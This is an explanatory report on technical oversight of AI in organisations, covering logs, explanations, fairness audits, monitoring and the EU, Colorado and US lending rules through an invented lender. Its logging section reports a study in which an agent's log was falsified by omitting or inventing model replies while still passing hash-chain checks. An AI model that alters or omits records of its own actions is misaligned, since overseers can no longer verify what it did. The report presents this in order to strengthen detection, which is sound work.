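# Technical oversight of AI systems in organisations and its effects on transparency, explainability and fairness

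## The controls and what they are meant to improve

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide on loans, shortlist job candidates, screen welfare claims and answer customers' questions. The system's output either takes effect directly or serves as a recommendation, which a member of staff accepts or rejects. These systems usually rely on a model, a program that has learned patterns from past cases. Even the people who built the model often cannot tell by reading it why it scored one person higher than another. Organisations therefore use technical controls, which are tools or procedures built into or around an AI system so that people can see, check or correct what it does. The law requires some controls, and organisations adopt others by choice. A system's provider is the company that builds or sells it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

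The controls fall into seven kinds:

- Logs record what the system received, what it produced and when, so that someone can reconstruct a case later.
- Explanation tools estimate why a model gave a particular output, for instance by ranking the inputs that counted most.
- Fairness audits compare outcomes and errors between groups, such as women and men.
- Published documentation and notices let outsiders know that a system is in use, what it is for and how it performed in tests.
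- Human review interfaces are the screens on which a member of staff sees a recommendation and accepts or overrides it.
- Monitoring tracks inputs and results over weeks and months and raises an alert when they shift.
- Runtime filters check inputs or outputs while the system runs and can block or change them.

Researchers use several names for these controls, including "responsible AI tools" and "AI governance tools". *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the research group World Privacy Forum, defines the second term broadly, as anything used for "mapping, measuring, or managing AI systems and their risks". This includes questionnaires and practical guidance as well as software. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) covers a still broader range, listing 831 measures drawn from 13 frameworks. They include monitoring, audits, documentation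 and routes for complaint, as well as organisational measures such as board oversight, whistleblower protection and rules on conflicts of interest. About 30% of the measures concern this kind of organisational governance and oversight. Technical controls depend on them, since a log is of little use if nobody is responsible for reading it.

### A lender and the people around its systems

The worked example is an invented lender that receives 50,000 loan applications a year. For each one, a model predicts the chance that the applicant will default (fail to repay). If the chance is above 20%, the model recommends refusal and a loan officer decides. The model recommends refusal 22,520 times a year, which is 45% of all applications and about 90 each working day. The lender also runs an assistant built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to handle 300,000 messages from applicants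 a year.

The two systems need different checks. The default model produces a single number, and the lender eventually learns whether the prediction was right for each person who gets a loan. The assistant produces free text, and there is often no single correct answer to compare it with.

The lender is the deployer of both systems, and also the provider if it built them itself. A data scientist tests the default model and measures how often it is wrong. The loan officers are the reviewers, who see the model's recommendation and make the decision. An auditor from inside or outside the organisation checks the system against a standard. According to *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), internal auditors work with information from within the system, while external auditors typically have only public information and the model's outputs, often without the training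 data. The applicant, whom the decision is about, usually sees the least.

The problems that oversight reveals depend on who is watching. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an example from hiring. A hiring manager judges for each applicant whether the system is adequate to use, a technician monitors a dashboard of fairness measures for the applicants as a whole, and a compliance officer assesses whether reported problems are fairness problems. Similarly, a loan officer at the lender who is reviewing a single file cannot see that the model rejects one group more often than another. The data scientist can see this, but has not read the letter in which an applicant explains a missed payment.

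### Three separate outcomes

Most of the benefits claimed for these controls concern transparency, explainability or fairness. A system is transparent to the extent that people can find out that an organisation uses it, what it is and what it did. It is explainable to the extent that people can learn why it gave a particular output. It is fair to the extent that its outcomes and errors do not differ unjustifiably between groups or between similar people.

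The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that it is now revising. In that document, transparency concerns "what happened" in the system, explainability concerns "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. This report treats interpretability as part of explainability. NIST also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily fair, though it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

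Fairness is the hardest of the three to define. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose guidelines Laine and colleagues used as one of their starting points, included both freedom from bias and the ability to contest a decision in fairness. A lender that refused two groups at equal rates but gave neither a way to appeal could meet the first requirement and fail the second. NIST gives the example of a system that makes roughly even predictions across groups but is still unfair because people with disabilities cannot use it.

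A control can improve one outcome without changing the others. Suppose an employer logs every step of a screening system that rejects 10% of the men and 20% of the women who would have done the job well. The log helps an auditor look for this gap, but closing it requires changing the system or how people use it.

An old-fashioned scorecard adds up points for income, savings and years in a job, so any analyst can explain a result in a minute. If the bank never mentions the scorecard to applicants, explainability is high for staff but transparency is very low for applicants. A bank can also publish a full technical description of a complex model and still leave a refused applicant with no idea what counted against her. A data scientist who retrains that model to narrow a gap between groups may make it fairer without making any refusal easier to understand.

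Fairness can also change between the model's recommendation and the final decision. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, cite research on a child-abuse hotline, where staff made different decisions from the same algorithmic output and senior call workers were more likely to pass a report on for investigation. At the lender, the model might treat two groups alike while loan officers overrule it more often for one of them. A fairness audit of the model's recommendations alone would miss this difference.

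### What people perceive and what researchers measure

An organisation can ask people whether they trust a system, find it fair or feel that they understand it. It can also measure whether reviewers catch more of the system's mistakes, or whether the gap in refusal rates between groups shrinks. These two kinds of result can conflict.

A draft taxonomy of AI risk from NIST (2021) separates accuracy and error rates from "how AI systems are perceived". It places transparency and explainability in the second group because both depend on how well a person can understand the system. That is reasonable, but neither is merely a matter of opinion. A researcher can test understanding, for example by asking loan officers to predict what the model will do with a new application.

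Studies have measured trust more than any other perception, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They report that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately, which roughly means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

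In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants' trust in the AI was only loosely related to their tendency to follow its recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.18, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how often people followed the advice. The pooled figure is shaky, however, because the correlations reported within the separate experimental groups were negative. Low trust can be useful when it prompts people to check the AI's claims, as it did for one participant: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

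Notices about human involvement raise the same difficulty. According to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), people are more likely to trust an AI system when they learn that a human takes part in the decision, yet humans have performed poorly as overseers. The lender could therefore win trust by announcing that an officer reviews every recommended refusal, even if the officers catch no more mistakes. Perceptions of a decision are not evidence that it was sound, but they still matter because an applicant who thinks it arbitrary may never appeal.

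### Reading an effect size

Researchers usually test a control by comparing people who have it with people who do not. Studies measure the results on different scales, such as correct decisions, time in minutes, or trust from 1 to 7. To make the results comparable, researchers calculate a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average.

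Suppose loan officers judge 100 old applications, and the researchers know who repaid. Officers without explanations get 70 right on average, officers with explanations get 74, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is then

(74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average officer with explanations does better than about 66% of the officers without them. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but how much an effect matters depends on the setting. If officers behaved at work as they did in the test, four more correct decisions per hundred would come to about 900 a year over the lender's 22,520 cases. An effect of 0.4 on trust would not imply any increase in correct decisions.

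A study observes only a sample of people, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With 40 officers in each condition, the interval around 0.4 runs from about −0.04 to 0.84. It includes zero, so the explanations may have had no effect, but they may also have helped a great deal. With 400 officers in each condition, the interval narrows to between 0.26 and 0.54, and it is no longer plausible that the explanations had no effect. When the result is a ratio between two groups, 1 means the groups are equal, so an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference.

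### How few tools anyone has tested

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue in July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, and far fewer tools served explainability. One explanation Papademas and colleagues offer is that organisations find it easier to make information available than to make decisions understandable. The counts rely on the OECD's own labels and show which tools people have built, not whether they work.

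Kuehnert and colleagues examined 226 responsible-AI tools and found evidence of validation for only 82 (36.3%), even though they counted hypothetical case studies. They considered only validation reported by the tools' creators, so independent tests may exist for some of the others, but an organisation choosing a tool is unlikely to look for them. Of the 82 tools, 78% addressed the work of developers, while only 11% addressed people who use a system's output, such as loan officers, and 9.8% addressed the communities it affects.

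Validation can also mean several things. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) separates usability (how easily people can use a tool), efficacy (whether it produces the intended result in ideal conditions) and effectiveness (whether it does so in actual use). For a fairness toolkit at the lender, usability would mean that the data scientist can run it, efficacy that it finds a gap researchers planted in test data, and effectiveness that unjustified differences between applicants shrink after the lender adopts it. The study covered 37 publications on 27 tools. Most evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness. Evaluators often watched one person work alone on a public dataset, such as a well-known German set of credit records. Such a session cannot show whether a manager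 would act on what the tool found. The 27 tools were chosen for variety, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Explanation tools are meant to make models understandable to people, but few papers on explainability report studies with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and identified 128 (0.7%) that had run any kind of human study. The keyword search will have missed a few, and some of the papers may be purely mathematical and make no claim about human readers. Even if the true share were five times as high, it would be below 4%.

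For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found plenty of tools for evaluating systems, but far fewer for discovering harms or pressing organisations to act on findings. Many auditors adapted existing tools or built their own. Auditors also struggled to get sound data and to apply consistent standards. The difficulty with standards is partly conceptual. Laine and colleagues reviewed research on ethics-based auditing, which checks systems against ethical principles, and found that researchers differ on whether they treat those principles as technical or social properties, and on whether they judge the process or the outcome. Two auditors could therefore certify the same system as fair after checking different things.

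An untested tool can itself do harm, because people act on its results. Kaye and Dixon warn of false confidence. They reviewed 18 governance tools used by governments and international bodies, and VentureBeat reported that 38% included "faulty fixes" for problems such as unfairness or poor explanations. Some of these relied on measurement methods that had proved unsuitable outside their intended use. A lender that applied such a method to its model for predicting loan defaults could get a reassuring score and stop looking for problems.

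## Deciding which controls a system needs

An organisation cannot sensibly choose controls until it knows which AI systems it has and which decisions they affect. Choosing controls therefore involves four steps: listing the systems in use, rating the decisions they affect, finding out how much of each system the organisation can inspect, and matching controls to legal duties and remaining risks.

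### Listing the systems

The inventory should cover AI systems the organisation has built or bought, as well as AI features embedded in other software. Embedded features are the easiest to miss. For example, a routine update may add a tool to the lender's document software that flags payslips as suspicious. Purchase records won't show this, nor will they show a loan officer pasting applicants' letters into a public chatbot to summarise them. Whoever compiles the inventory therefore has to ask each team what it uses and each vendor what its products predict or generate.

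A useful inventory entry gives the system's name and version, its provider, its purpose, the data it takes in, the decision it contributes to and the person responsible for it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators and numbered SR 26-2, describes inventories as common practice among banks. An inventory should hold enough information to show the risks of each model and of all the models together. The combined risk matters when several models share a data source, since an error in one credit bureau's files could distort a default prediction, a fraud check and a credit limit at once.

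Legal definitions are a poor guide to what belongs on the list. The bank guidance leaves out simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, and generative AI. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027, leaves out spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A home-made points table in a spreadsheet could fall outside both definitions and still lead an organisation to reject the wrong people.

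### Rating the decisions

The bank guidance bases a model's materiality on its purpose and the bank's exposure to it, meaning how much business depends on its output. A bank may do little more than identify an immaterial model and monitor its performance, while a material one warrants rigorous testing. Materiality measures danger to the bank, because the guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences. A model that decides which 200 struggling borrowers get a payment holiday could therefore be rated immaterial even though its decisions are critical for those borrowers.

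An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth only €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on its ruling, confirms that the customer was entitled to an explanation. It is therefore safer to rate each system twice, once for the organisation and once for the people affected, and to base the controls on the higher rating. The rating for people depends on what they stand to lose, how many of them there are and whether they could reverse a wrong decision in time.

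Having a person make the final decision does not by itself lower the rating. Under the Colorado law, a system "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or recommending. The lender's default model meets that test even though a loan officer decides every case.

### How access limits the choice

A deployer's access to a system limits which controls it can use. If it built the model, it can examine everything. If it bought the model, it may be able to submit data and receive scores without seeing how the model computes them. If the AI is a feature inside another product, staff may see only a result on a screen.

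| Access | What the deployer can do itself | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Own model | Log every step, apply any explanation tool, audit, retrain | Nothing |
| Vendor model that accepts test data | Log inputs and outputs, vary the inputs to see what changes the score, audit results by group, monitor | Version numbers, known limits, kinds of training data, notice of updates |
| Interface only | Record what staff saw and decided, compare decisions with later results | Logs, explanations, test results and almost everything else |

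The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology, but it expects banks to validate the models they buy. A bank can compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes without having any of that information. For example, it could check whether about 10% of borrowers with a predicted 10% chance of default did default. This check covers only people who got a loan.

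The best time to get access is before signing the contract. A buyer can ask for the right to run test cases, warning of new versions, and reasons it can give to applicants it refuses. From January, Colorado will require developers to give deployers some of this, including the system's intended uses, known limits, categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers may protect trade secrets, but must tell the deployer if they withhold information the deployer needs for its notices.

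A fairness audit also requires data on who belongs to which group, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended its AI Act, lets deployers as well as providers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This provision does not require them to test for bias.

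### Duties in the European Union

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, one list of these systems, includes those used in employment, education and credit assessment, so it covers the lender's default model. Providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically and to allow human oversight, and must give deployers instructions that explain the systems' accuracy and limits. Deployers must assign competent overseers, keep the logs and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Before a lender uses AI to assess credit, it must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights.

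None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed these dates mainly because national authorities were not ready and the technical standards were late. A provider that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, it has only the law's general wording, such as the requirement that people can oversee the system effectively. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

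Systems already in use on the start date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives the lender a reason to leave an old model unchanged. This could harm applicants, because a model that predicts default loses accuracy through drift, a change over time in the data it receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes.

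Article 86 of the Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, which the amendment did not postpone. It entitles them to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can use it yet, because the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system.

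Data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. In SCHUFA, the EU court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that SCHUFA did not settle how much a company must explain. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling did so in February 2025. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, not just hand over the algorithm, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

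The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. The lender might write, "If your monthly debt payments had been €300 lower, our estimate of your risk of default would have been 19% instead of 26%." That would have put the applicant below the 20% threshold. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The lender therefore cannot assume that a vendor's confidentiality clause allows it to withhold the information.

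### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law omits mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. That duty would have required organisations to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from using an AI system.

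The remaining duties concern what the organisation tells people and what they can do about a decision. From 1 January 2027, a lender must give notice that it uses an automated system, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also offer a simple way to request details such as the system's name, version and developer and the sources of the data. The applicant can have incorrect data corrected, but not a prediction or score. The lender must keep records for three years.

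A refused applicant can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and access to the primary evidence, and must not accept the system's output by default. If officers followed every recommendation to refuse, the lender would send 22,520 refusal notices a year. If one recipient in 20 asked for a review, staff would reopen about 1,100 cases a year.

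Some details depend on rules that Colorado's Attorney General must adopt by 1 January. The Attorney General's Office published a draft on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft sets detailed standards for material influence, the content of refusal notices and meaningful human review. The statute's effective-date clause does not make the law's start conditional on these rules being ready, although Davis Polk treats it as conditional.

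The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the Act after xAI sued, while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the Attorney General confirmed he would not enforce it. Both may be true. The case was still pending in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). A lender would still be unwise to wait, since the January date has not yet changed.

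### Lending rules in the United States

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender cannot simply state that the applicant's score was too low. It can give "debts too high for your income" as a reason, and it does not have to say how much lower the debts should have been, which a counterfactual explanation would include. In Colorado, the lender can use the same letter to comply with federal and state law if it adds what the state requires.

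For decades, the federal Regulation B recognised disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed this "effects test" with effect from 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A model that predicts loan defaults rarely has race or sex among its inputs, so on this reading a gap in refusal rates would not by itself break the law.

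The courts may disagree with the new interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the courts' likely response as unclear. A lender that stopped measuring the gap would be relying on the courts to uphold the new interpretation. The official summary of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) does not list the duty to give reasons among the provisions the rule amends.

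Bank regulators also loosened their approach. Their April 2026 guidance on model risk, which replaced a 2011 version, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the corresponding bulletin from the national bank regulator, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative systems that the new guidance leaves out.

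### Duties about outcomes or about disclosure

Colorado's change of course reflects a wider disagreement. Some laws make organisations responsible for preventing unjustified differences between groups, while others require them to inform people and give them a way to challenge a decision. New York City's Local Law 144 falls between the two, because it requires employers to publish audits of hiring tools but doesn't limit how much results can differ between groups.

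The main argument for duties about outcomes is that an applicant cannot see a gap in outcomes between groups, even if her refusal letter is accurate. Only the lender has the data to detect the gap, and without a duty the lender may prefer not to look. Disclosure also relies on people who have just lost a loan or a job to challenge the decision, and they may lack the time or confidence to appeal.

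Supporters of disclosure can reply that a regulator can easily check whether a letter went out, whereas people disagree about which gaps are unjustified. A lender liable for a gap it cannot explain might stop serving some applicants. Disclosure also catches mistakes that a group comparison would miss, such as another person's unpaid bill in an applicant's file. Disclosure has been easier to defend politically too. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination even after the state had repealed it.

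The 2024 Act never applied, so nobody knows whether it would have narrowed any gaps. In principle, disclosure suits individual errors and outcome duties suit group differences, so neither can replace the other. Colorado's new duties may be hard to enforce. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the new law, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem, and the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, based on 0.4 of a full-time post. However, state discrimination law still applies and complying with the new law is no defence, so a lender that sent every required letter could still face a claim over a gap it had never measured.

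### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission estimated that the time users spend on human oversight would cost a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

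These figures are averages for a proposal that lawmakers later changed, for instance by adding the assessment of fundamental rights. They are also a poor guide to the lender's costs, because the cost of oversight depends far more on the number of decisions than on the number of systems. Spread over 22,520 recommended refusals, €5,000 to €8,000 is 22 to 36 cents a case. If an officer costs €30 an hour, that pays for 27 to 43 seconds, which is hardly enough to open a file and read the applicant's letter.

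### Controls for the lender's two systems

Suppose the lender built its default model and rents the language model behind its assistant. The default model rates high on both scales because it affects the whole loan portfolio and can leave an applicant unable to pay for a home repair or a car. The lender has full access to this model, so it can apply any of the controls. Under the AI Act, the lender would also be the model's provider and would have a provider's duties from December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems applies.

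The assistant answers questions and takes no part in the decision, so the law requires much less. In the EU, people must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency duties generally apply from August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone this disclosure duty. Colorado's law on automated decisions exempts such an assistant only if nobody intends or configures it for lending decisions and a usage policy forbids using its output for that purpose. The lender would lose the exemption if it had the assistant rate how reliable applicants sounded and passed the rating to loan officers.

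The assistant can cause harm even though it is lightly regulated. If it gave a wrong answer about eligibility in one message in a thousand, that would be 300 wrong answers a year, and some of the people who received them might never apply. Those people would not appear in the default model's records or in any audit of refusals.

| Control | Default model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Inputs, score, model version and officer's decision | Messages, answers and model version, with a date for deletion |
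| Explanation | Specific reasons for each refusal, and a change that would have altered the score | A link to the lending policy behind each answer |
| Fairness audit | Refusals and errors by group, before and after the officer's decision | Accuracy of answers to people writing in different languages |
| Documentation and notices | Notice on the application form, letter after a refusal | Notice that the applicant is talking to an AI system |
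| Human review | An officer decides, and a different one hears appeals | Transfer to a member of staff on request |
| Monitoring | Predicted defaults compared with actual ones | Weekly check of a sample of answers |
| Runtime filter | Stops impossible inputs, such as a negative income | Blocks promises or predictions about a loan decision |

For the default model, the law in at least one of these places requires or will require the log, the reasons, the notices and the human review. No US rule described here expressly requires the fairness audit, but the lender should carry it out anyway, because the law on disparate impact is unsettled and an undetected gap would do harm. For the assistant, most of the effort should go into the filter and the weekly sample. The logs should come first for both systems, because staff will need them to write an accurate refusal letter, hear an appeal or find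 out what the assistant told someone.

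## Recording what the system did

A loan applicant refused in November may complain in March. By then the lender may have retrained the model, the credit bureau may have corrected her file, and the loan officer may have left. Staff can answer her properly only if the lender stored everything that went into the decision at the time.

### What a decision record holds

To reconstruct a decision, staff need a record of the inputs, the exact model version, its settings, its output and what people did with that output. The record below is for the applicant in the earlier example of a counterfactual explanation.

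| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 42,118 |
| Inputs as received | Application form and credit report, stored as they arrived on 3 November 2026 at 09:12:08; income €2,900 a month, debt payments €850 a month |
| Inputs as the model used them | Debt payments 29% of income; one missed payment in two years |
| Versions | Default model 4.2; training data of July 2026; data-preparation code 118 |
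| Settings | Recommend refusal above 20% |
| Output | 26% chance of default, refusal recommended, 09:12:11 |
| Explanation shown | Debt payments too high for income; 19% if they were €300 lower |
| Reviewer's action | Officer 17 opened the case at 14:36:02 and accepted the recommendation at 14:37:50 |
| Final outcome | Refused; letter sent 4 November; no repayment data, because there was no loan |

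The record holds the inputs twice because errors can arise between the form and the model. If the software treated a weekly income as a monthly one, the model's input would show only a very low income, and staff would need the original form to see why. The record also needs the settings because they can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. If the lender had lowered its threshold from 25% to 20% in October, an applicant with a score of 22% would have passed in September and failed in November.

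Staff may also need to know why version 4.2 was in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging the human decisions behind a system alongside the technical events. At the lender, these would include who approved the new version, which test results they relied on, and any exception they granted. Without such entries, an investigator has to piece the history together from emails, configuration files and people's memories.

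### Traces for language models and agents

A language model's answer depends on the question, the instructions the lender wrote, earlier messages, and any documents the software retrieved. Some assistants are agents, in which the model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as looking up a file and then sending an email. Reconstructing what an agent did requires a trace, the linked record of every step it took on one request. The record of each step includes the number of the trace and the number of the step that triggered it.

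Suppose a self-employed applicant asks the lender's assistant which documents to send, and the assistant emails a checklist. The trace would hold the following:

| Step | What the trace holds |
|---|---|
| Message arrives | Text, time and conversation number |
| Software searches the lending policy | Search terms, and the version of each passage found |
| Model is called | Full prompt, model version, settings and answer |
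| Agent looks up the application | Tool used, application number, permission relied on and result |
| Agent sends the checklist | Recipient, file, who approved the email and when |
| Filter checks the reply | Rule applied, and the text the applicant finally saw |

If the checklist was wrong, staff can use the trace to find the cause. If the policy passage was outdated, someone must update the document. If the passage was correct but the answer misstated it, the fault is in the model or its instructions.

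Approvals are harder to record than they look. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each attachment and its recipient in advance, on a server that issues permissions. For one email, the records from the agent, the permission server and the mail system match. For another, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log contains no permission, which disproves the firm's claim. For a third, a storage migration destroyed the server's log, so nobody can tell whether a permission existed. To prove the claim, the firm would have to find a valid permission for every email the mail system delivered.

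### Logging conventions and standards

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI give each item in a trace a standard name, so that tools from different companies can read the same records. For each call to a model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover the provider, the settings, the length of the prompt and answer, and any error. They list the model requested separately from the model that answered. The two can differ, for example when a request for "gpt-4" goes to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists later additions for document retrieval and tool calls.

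These conventions make recording the text of prompts and answers optional, and include a warning that the text is likely to contain personal information. A lender that kept the logging software's default settings might therefore know that the assistant wrote a 180-token answer at 10:02, but not what the answer was. The conventions are still in development, so names may change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

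Two draft standards cover logging more broadly. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. According to Zhao, the international draft reached its final ballot stage on 28 August 2026, and the European draft was still under approval in late September.

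CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier version of the international draft, lists what a log entry can include: a time, a source, a type of event, the content and a level of severity. It tells organisations to choose which events to log according to risk, but notes that developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association VDE, names three occasions for logging: normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention.

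The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, well enough for a provider or authority to verify that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is narrower than reconstructing one person's decision. A provider could use a log to verify that model 4.2 ran as intended all November and still not know why application 42,118 failed. The lender therefore needs a fuller record than this definition implies.

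### Making changes to the log visible

A log is weak evidence if the organisation under investigation can quietly edit it. Hash chaining makes edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash. The chain works as follows:

1. The software joins a fixed starting value to the first record and stores the hash of the two together.
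2. It joins that hash to the second record and stores the hash of the result.
3. It continues in this way, so each hash depends on all the records before it. In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where H is the hash function, rᵢ is record number i and ‖ means "joined to".
4. An auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning and looks for the first one that differs from the stored value.

If a manager changes the reason for a refusal in record 8,104, the record no longer matches its hash. If the manager replaces that hash too, record 8,105 fails the check, and so on to the end of the log.

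Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must therefore still trust an organisation that keeps its own log. The usual remedy is to regularly deposit the latest hash somewhere the organisation cannot alter it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, suggests locked storage or a public log.

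The outside copy also protects the end of the log. If someone deletes the latest 50 records, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Replaying the chain alone therefore cannot confirm that nobody has shortened the log, contrary to what Ojewale and colleagues write. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own logging software.

### Events that never reached the log

Hash chaining protects records after the software has written them, but it cannot show whether the software left out or invented an event. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by making a coding agent's software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check.

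A second record, kept outside the agent's software, exposed all 28. It captured the messages between the software and the model, and the programs the agent ran. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing the two records before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly flag any of the 84 unaltered logs as containing invented material.

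Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is being dishonest. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted from its logs tool calls that the model had requested. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

The lender's mail system logs every letter, so the lender already has a second record of its refusals. Staff can match refusal letters to decision records to find refusals missing from the decision log and applicants who may never have heard the result.

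### How long to keep records and who may read them

A record complete enough to replay contains a lot of personal data. EU data-protection law requires data minimisation, which means holding only the personal data needed for the purpose. The lender needs full records to hear appeals and correct mistakes, but each extra year of storage increases the amount of data that a thief or a curious employee could find.

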